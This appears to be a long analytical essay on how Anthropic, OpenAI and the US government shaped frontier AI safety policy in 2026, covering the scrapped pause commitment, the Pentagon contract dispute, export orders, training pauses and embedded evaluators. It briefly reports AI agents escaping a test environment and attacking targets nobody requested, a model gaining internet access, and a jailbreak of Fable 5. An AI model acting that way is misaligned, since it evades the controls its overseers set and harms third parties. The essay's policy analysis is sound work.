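GovAI did not expect Anthropic to pause even with the commitment in place, partly because of the escape clause. Others had taken the promise more seriously. According to Mowshowitz, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a binding commitment. Habryka said employees also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

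When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pause commitment. He later said he had meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

The text of version 1.0 partly supports both sides. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the trust, but the company wrote that it expected most changes to be incremental. Drake Thomas, another employee, admitted that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. His admission is good evidence that the critics had not simply misread the document.

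But many of these critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but should still answer for having made it. Mowshowitz thinks abandoning the commitment openly was more honest than quietly breaking it just before a release would have been. He now treats Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent, though in the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he expects the new documents to have some influence on what the company does.

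GovAI compares three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. GovAI prefers the last, because a company that relied on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. But GovAI thinks Anthropic could have offered more in return, such as minimum staffing for the goals in its roadmap.

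### How the policy worked inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's account is the most detailed description of how the RSP worked in practice. He has reasons to criticize the old version, because he replaced it and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. But he also helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, so he is partly criticizing his own work.

He agrees with Anthropic that the RSP led to its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Researchers gave them priority largely because the policy required protection against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). Engineers also had to fit the filters into the systems that serve customers without making those systems too slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partner companies selling access to the models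 used the same protections.

These people had different managers and priorities, and some doubted that the danger was serious. The RSP made clear to all of them that the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, met regularly with the departments involved. Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on how the safeguards worked. When someone later proposed weakening a filter, colleagues would point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update to the report. Karnofsky is not sure that the filters deserved so much effort, but he doubts Anthropic would have achieved the same protection without something like the RSP.

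The results for security were more mixed. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to need roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. Karnofsky reports that it hired more security staff and limited how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. But he worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from more ordinary security. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered employees with authorized access to the weights. Anthropic settled this in version 2.2 by excluding sophisticated insiders, the same month it activated the safeguards. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on insider theft, but the timing shows how a forcing function can create pressure to narrow a requirement as well as to meet it.

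The next level was much harder to reach. Karnofsky says declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have required a pause and badly damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were below those thresholds or that the safeguards would be ready in time. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

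This pressure can affect even honest evaluators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a dangerous model would mean a loss of 100 and that there is a 40% chance a model has crossed a threshold. The expected loss from not declaring it is 40. The company should therefore declare it if the resulting loss is 10, because it only has to add filters, but not if the loss is 80, because it has to stop training. The evidence is the same in both cases, but an evaluator who knows about the pause will want a much higher probability before raising the alarm.

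Anthropic's published assessments involved considerable judgement. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. It admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required stronger safety arguments, not an automatic pause, so the conclusion is not evidence that fear of a pause decided the result.

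Version 3.0 drops the pause commitment, which removes the pressure on the people judging whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could instead have let an outsider decide, so that the people who would suffer from a pause were not judging the evidence. Karnofsky favours outside review but considers it experimental, because few organizations have both the expertise and the independence. Outside review would also not have addressed his objection to pausing alone.

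### Strategy, repair or new people

Strategy explains the timing quite well. The pause commitment hardly constrained Anthropic in 2023, when its models were far from the higher thresholds. By early 2026 its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years, so the promise might soon have forced it to pause. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". A company interested only in appearances might have kept the promise until the last moment, but Karnofsky argues that a change made just before a release would have looked worse and encouraged other companies to drop their own promises when they became inconvenient.

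Routine repair explains more of the change's content. Anthropic had already revised the RSP after smaller failures. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. Version 3.0 keeps what staff had found useful, including the existing safeguards, the written reports and the officer in charge. The roadmap is still meant as a forcing function, but it sets goals that the people responsible for them think they can meet. Karnofsky presents the whole change mainly as correcting design flaws. Under the organizational process model, however, sharp changes should follow a visible failure or a financial shock, and the pause commitment had not yet failed in public.

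Karnofsky's arrival also matters, because he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the RSP as his main task and began pushing for the new approach in February. The change took a year, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved it only shortly before its release. But the founders who had made the original promise still ran the company, and they accepted the change. Thomas says staff could read early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025, so Karnofsky probably wasn't the only person who wanted one. The internal politics model would predict a losing faction, and there is little sign of one, although a long dispute could have happened in private.

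The most likely explanation combines strategy, routine and internal politics. On this account, Anthropic's leaders became willing to give up the pause commitment because models were approaching the thresholds, experience with the old routine shaped its replacement, and Karnofsky pushed the work through. If someone else in his job would have kept the commitment until a model crossed a threshold, Karnofsky mainly affected when it was dropped.

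### Whether the loosening spread

Anthropic was not the only company with an exception for careless competitors:

| Policy | Date | What triggers the exception | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Loosen its restrictions after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | October 2024 | Another developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards and press for US regulation |
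| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some protections itself |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements and say so publicly |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | February 2026 | None needed | Proceed without the strongest safeguards, except as Appendix A requires |

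OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions of the three that appeared in 2024 and 2025. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase them. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The wider exceptions appeared within about six months of one another, with Anthropic's first, so they could have spread by imitation, as the frameworks had. But all three companies could have taken the idea from METR, which had suggested such an exception in 2023, and they also faced the same competition.

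Google DeepMind's version is closest to what Anthropic did a year later. In February 2025 it described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would do little good if only one company adopted them. Anthropic may have borrowed this distinction, but its staff were already discussing a new approach in January, so the two companies could have reached it separately.

GovAI feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without offering anything in return. Zhu found that most changes to existing commitments weakened or moved them, but that finding also covers changes made before February 2026, so it doesn't show whether GovAI was right. A company that was really copying Anthropic would probably adopt something like the roadmap and Risk Reports along with the weaker promise. A company that cited Anthropic's example when dropping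 its conditions for pausing, but published no new risk assessments, would be using the precedent as an excuse.

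## Government pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Dario Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, who gave the company three days to accept new contract terms. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of the deadline. In June the US government restricted both companies' newest models, and both companies complied. Coercive pressure, meaning demands from those an organization depends on, should make companies that depend on the same authority more alike. The two companies' responses roughly fit this prediction in June but apparently not in February.

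### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

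Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also thought that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth's deadline was 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic missed it, he would label the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company.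 A formal letter confirming the supply chain label arrived on March 4.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Their wording differs from that of the Anthropic conditions the Pentagon had just rejected, although Tom's Hardware called the two sets "functionally identical". OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy. Anthropic's prohibition would have applied whatever the law allowed.

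OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at the time, so later changes would not weaken it. The contract text OpenAI published cites a dated version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons for its testing requirements, but the clause on human control has no date.

On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The ban partly addressed Anthropic's concern about gaps in the law, but it covers only intentional surveillance, and Anthropic was also worried about information that users collect unintentionally.

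OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI operates and can update, and its engineers work alongside the military. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivering it. Yet Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, justified the supply chain label partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. If that had been the Pentagon's main fear, OpenAI's terms should have worried it more than Anthropic's. The Pentagon probably cared more about who had the final say under the contract, or about how Anthropic had behaved in public.

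### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On August 27 the district court in California set aside one designation and the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. In his memo, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", but on March 4, two days after the memo's date, he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

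On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a broader law, which covers the risk that anyone, even with good intentions, might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. The dissenting judge warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

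On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but it cannot bar its contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

The courts disagree about the government's motive, and this affects what other labs risk by refusing. If the California court is right, a lab that refuses quietly may only lose a contract, but if the appeals court is right, refusing is enough to receive the label.

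### Why the companies diverged

When a government can buy from several suppliers, its pressure may lead them to make different choices. Suppose the Pentagon's business is worth 10 to a lab that has all of it and 5 to each of two labs that share it. Accepting the terms also does a lab 7 worth of harm, mainly by reducing trust among its staff and customers. If the other lab accepts, accepting is worth 5 − 7, or −2, so refusing, which is worth 0, is better. If the other lab refuses, accepting is worth 10 − 7, or 3. Two identical labs should therefore make different choices, because one lab's refusal makes the contract more valuable to the other.

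A penalty can lead both labs to make the same choice again. If a penalty of 3 lowers the payoff from refusing to −3, accepting is better whatever the other lab does, because it yields either −2 or 3. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a very large penalty, and it still refused. Either accepting would have hurt Anthropic much more than it hurt OpenAI, or Anthropic's leaders doubted that the penalty would last.

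The timing of OpenAI's deal fits this account. OpenAI says it had held back from classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, but it reached an agreement the day after Amodei's public refusal. It also says it wanted to calm the dispute, asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and opposed the label for Anthropic. A company that only wanted its rival's contract would have had no reason to ask for equal terms, although OpenAI gave up little by asking.

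The two companies may not have faced exactly the same pressure. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei wrote that the government disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for supporting AI regulation. He wrote it in anger on the day of the ban, but Trump had just called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". If the Pentagon would have accepted a compromise from OpenAI that it would not accept from Anthropic, the government caused some of the divergence. Coercive pressure had also partly worked on Anthropic, which had already given up most of its restrictions.

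Staff opinion probably made it easier for Anthropic to refuse, since the company recruits partly on its reputation for caution. It had less effect on OpenAI's decision. Altman told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, which suggests that he expected them to care. In March, after OpenAI had signed, some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Objections from OpenAI's employees may have encouraged the extra clause on surveillance, but there is no direct evidence of this.

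### Whether the refusal was a strategy

Publicly refusing to help with surveillance could have been good business for Anthropic, because it appeals to the researchers and customers on whom Amodei's race to the top depends. Michael believed something similar and accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its "own public relations".

The main evidence against this reading is the cost to Anthropic. Its two-year agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, but it told the court that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

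Suppose Anthropic's leaders expected the full ban to cost $3 billion but gave it only a 10% chance of surviving in court. The expected loss would be $300 million, plus up to $200 million from the Pentagon agreement. The gain in reputation would have to be worth as much as $500 million in revenue to justify refusing. A company competing for scarce researchers could conceivably gain that much, but it is a lot to risk on publicity. A company that mainly wanted publicity would also have had little reason to spend months trading draft contract language in private.

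Anthropic had an incentive to give the court a high estimate. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) had told customers that the label did not affect the vast majority of them. Both statements can be true, because the formal letter was much narrower than the ban Hegseth had announced. Anthropic still went public in November, so it survived the damage, but nobody could have been sure in February that it would.

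Conviction explains the refusal better. The two restrictions had been in Anthropic's military policy from the start, Amodei had defended similar limits in an essay in January, and he kept to them after Hegseth spelled out the consequences. But the same leaders dropped the pause commitment that week, so a general unwillingness to break promises does not explain the refusal. They had come to think that pausing alone would do no good, but they still believed the two uses were dangerous. The Pentagon does not seem to have influenced the change to the safety policy. Conviction and strategy may also have supported each other, since people who join Anthropic for its principles make it harder for its leaders to abandon those principles.

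### The restrictions in June

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, Anthropic received a US export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it disagreed with the order but would comply.

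The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that the filter would also block more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

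On June 26, OpenAI launched a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, with around 20 partners at first. The government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that complying was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

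| | Pentagon terms, February | New models, June |
|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | Permission for every lawful use | Control over who could use the newest models |
| Form of pressure | A contract demand, with threatened penalties for Anthropic | An order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI |
| Anthropic's response | Refused to allow two uses | Complied under protest and changed its safeguards |
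| OpenAI's response | Agreed, with conditions | Complied, but objected to the process |
| Could a rival gain from a refusal? | Yes, by taking the contract | Probably not |

### Why they moved closer

Legal compulsion is the most obvious reason Anthropic's behaviour changed. The company's leaders and the government were the same in both disputes, which were about 15 weeks apart. In February the leaders could lawfully turn down a contract and challenge the punishment in court, but in June they would have broken the law by keeping the models available to foreign users.

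But the government also wanted something different in June. Anthropic had said publicly that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, although it wanted a fair and transparent legal process. Withdrawing a model did not require Anthropic to help with anything it considered wrong. Amodei's convictions are therefore consistent with both decisions. An order under the Defense Production Act to allow the two prohibited uses would have tested whether legal force or conviction better explains Anthropic's decisions, but Hegseth never carried out his threat to issue one.

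Relations had also improved by June. In April Anthropic was briefing officials on an earlier Mythos model, and it later worked with several departments on Trump's June executive order about advanced AI. It had more to gain from cooperation than when Hegseth gave it three days to sign.

OpenAI received only a request, so formal legal force cannot explain its decision. But it had just seen what could happen to a model already on the market. A lab that could not release its best model would lose sales to almost everyone, whereas refusing the Pentagon's terms risked the loss of a contract and any penalties that followed.

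OpenAI also could not gain much from defiance. Fable 5 was offline, so on competitive grounds alone OpenAI should have released GPT-5.6 as widely as possible to take Anthropic's customers. It gave up little by not doing so, because Fable 5 returned five days after the preview began, but OpenAI could not count on that when it agreed to the limits.

Some of the similarity had other causes. Anthropic had limited its earlier Mythos model to selected partners in April, before any order. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve customers one by one or to allow so few. Coercive pressure therefore better explains the strictness of OpenAI's limits than its decision to release the model in stages.

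### Licensing without published rules

The executive order, which Trump signed on June 2, told agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models. Fortune (2026) reports that this access could last up to 30 days before a broader release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. A company may decline to give early access, but the government has shown that it can force a model off the market three days after release, so a cautious executive will treat early access as compulsory.

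The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. Conner adds that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

Secrecy about the rules could make the labs more alike, though neither company's behaviour in June would show this. A lab that is unsure of the rules has good reason to copy the last release the government approved, including the number of partners and the length of the preview, even if its own model carries different risks. If it knew the rules, it could look for its own way to satisfy them. An outsider who later noticed the resemblance might attribute it to government orders, although no official had asked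 for those details.

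## Delays and outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026

In July 2026 workers at AI companies petitioned over the pace of AI development. In the following months, OpenAI paused some of its training twice, Anthropic postponed its next large training run, and both companies brought in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as employees. Both also signed a White House accord that covered outside evaluation. The companies gave different reasons for these similar steps, so the dates and details help distinguish routine, strategy and imitation as explanations.

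### OpenAI pauses and Anthropic does not

A petition requires nothing of a company until someone there acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August 19 all the frontier companies had settled on the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. If researchers at several labs shared the petitioners' worries, each company would have felt similar pressure from its own staff and would not have needed to copy the others. But adopting a word commits a company to little, and Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

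On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The company said it paused because its models had escaped a test environment in the Hugging Face incident, and because there was preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be "Critical" for cyberattacks. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development at that level.

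During the pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and stopped much of its work on Astra until it could move that work to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and some Astra training continued. OpenAI's new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

The dates suggest the written rule did not start the pause. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, but if the two-week pause was over by August 18, it had begun by August 4. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it also wrote that it had halted some riskier work immediately after the incident. The organizational process model predicts this order, a visible failure followed by a repair close to it.

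The rule probably still influenced how long OpenAI held back the Astra work. If OpenAI had fully decoupled its framework from its practice, it would have ignored the threshold or found that Astra fell below it. But OpenAI applied the rule only in part, since some development continued, and it was already rewriting the framework.

Anthropic did not copy the pause. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the part of that report on misaligned models for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's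 safeguards.

### Amodei's essay and OpenAI's second pause

By early September, leaders at both companies wanted the industry to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said so first. In a policy statement, OpenAI supported common international rules on when development should slow or stop.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed within days. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought every frontier company should behave as though the incident had happened to it. On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to the same shock, like the people in Weber's example who all open their umbrellas when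 it starts to rain.

Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking whatever its rivals did. It exposed the company to criticism but did not slow its training, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Strategy explains this division well. Anthropic took the least burdensome step alone and made the other two depend on other companies, as one would expect from a lab that had decided in February that pausing alone would do no good.

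According to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, but not less capable ones. This pause was shorter than the one in August but broader, because the August pause had covered only some reinforcement learning. OpenAI resumed frontier training with no live internet connection.

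In August OpenAI had said it was isolating risky work from the internet, so the second failure was close to a problem it had just fixed. The routine explanation predicts both that OpenAI would stop after the failure and that it would restart once it had changed the part that failed. Strategy could also explain the pause, since OpenAI might have wanted to avoid another scandal, but it fits these details less well.

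### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused the delay.

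The company made other sacrifices too. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 people, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and some launches had slipped. Smaller-scale research continued.

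Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Both could be right, because they measure different things. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay could halve its lead, while dangerous capabilities would still arrive almost as soon because the rival keeps going. A less flattering possibility is that the delay also does little to set Anthropic back, because its researchers can use the time and computing power for other work that improves models.

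Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so if the new one would make that research 20% faster (an invented figure), they lose less than three days of progress.

The absence of an incident counts against the process model, which predicts that sharp changes follow failures, but less than it appears to. Amodei had already said that other companies should learn from the Hugging Face incident as if it were their own, and that Anthropic had had similar, less severe ones. Constantin also notes that, a few weeks before the essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. The policy no longer promised a pause, but staff who had worked with thresholds for years may still have treated this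 one as a reason to stop and check. METR's criticism in October may also have had some influence, although Amodei did not mention it as a cause.

Strategy can explain a short delay even if stopping would make no sense. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines that Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it leads and a 60% chance if someone else does. Suppose it has an even chance of leading, so the overall chance is 70%. Stopping would reduce this to 60%. If a six-week delay lowers the chance of leading only to 45%, then to break even, the extra care has to raise the 80% to about 82%:

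0.45 × 0.822 + 0.55 × 0.6 ≈ 0.70

OpenAI's pauses had also cost it time that autumn, so Anthropic had less to lose by waiting. But Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, so Anthropic could not assume that all its rivals were slowing down.

Amodei's essay also points to another strategic motive, winning support for legislation. He presented Anthropic's measures as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles" while asking Congress to write similar ones into law. A company is more convincing when it has already made sacrifices for the policy it lobbies for, so the delay makes Anthropic's request more credible, provided that the delay really was a sacrifice.

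Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Amodei's statement that the run had been due in November suggests otherwise, but outsiders cannot see the schedule. A third commenter replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Embedded evaluators might also be able to check whether the pause was real.

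Conviction is a better explanation for the delay than for the timing of the essays. Amodei said in September that the industry should slow down, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In November he accepted a six-week delay that no rival had agreed to match, though six weeks is only about 12% of a year.

### What the evaluators may see

Until autumn 2026, both companies could stop METR from publishing. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the company's August risk report but made no redactions. In June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

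On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and office space. Сизов's Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) quotes the terms in more detail. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators place resident examiners in large banks.

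OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The Anthropic terms below come from Сизов. The OpenAI terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and two outside reports, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

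| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Tools and data | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams use | Agreed areas only; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who lack prior approval |
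| What the company can remove | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential or non-public information, and all Transluce's results on internal-only models |
| What evaluators can say about removals | Whether they think a redaction was justified | How redactions affected their conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four outside evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

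OpenAI's programme is broader, though. Apollo's six people could put in 24 person-months if they all work full-time. METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic took roughly six person-months (the equivalent of about two and a half people for eleven weeks), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR will also study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so the committee could learn of problems from someone other than OpenAI's executives. Goodfire is a weaker check because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contracting.

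Anthropic's practice has also fallen short of its announcement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on November 5. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, saying that this evidence could help other developers. The work began in August, so the broad redaction right may date from an earlier agreement. After a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused on December 4 to supply the full report. White (2026) accepted in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

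In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that even full access would achieve little. METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. But METR discloses its ties, took no payment for the November assessment, and has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. I think Gyges is right that METR lacks authority but too quick to infer that it can't find or report anything important.

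Anthropic's decision to let METR in is still evidence against complete decoupling there, since a decoupled organization should avoid inspection. OpenAI's narrower terms are weaker evidence against complete decoupling at OpenAI.

### Copying, the accord or earlier plans

On September 12, within days of Amodei's essay, Altman made almost the same promise of employee-like access, so he was very probably responding to Anthropic. He may have copied a practice he thought wise, or worried about losing recruits and public trust to a rival that looked more open. Amodei's idea of a race to the top predicts the second motive, but the promise alone is consistent with either.

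The programmes were already under way or planned before Altman's pledge. METR's staff started work at Anthropic on August 12, a month before the pledge, so Amodei was partly promising something that had already begun. OpenAI said on August 18 that it intended to involve outside organizations, and *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how it had already been using outside testers. Apollo said in late September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that it had spent a couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator. It argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The evaluators were therefore promoting the idea themselves, and METR was working with both companies. Shared advisers had helped to spread the safety frameworks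 in the same way.

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge is weaker than Amodei's, because a company could keep it without giving anyone employee-like access. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it cited the accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's promise. He reads this as a retreat, although he is glad the programme exists and thinks nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

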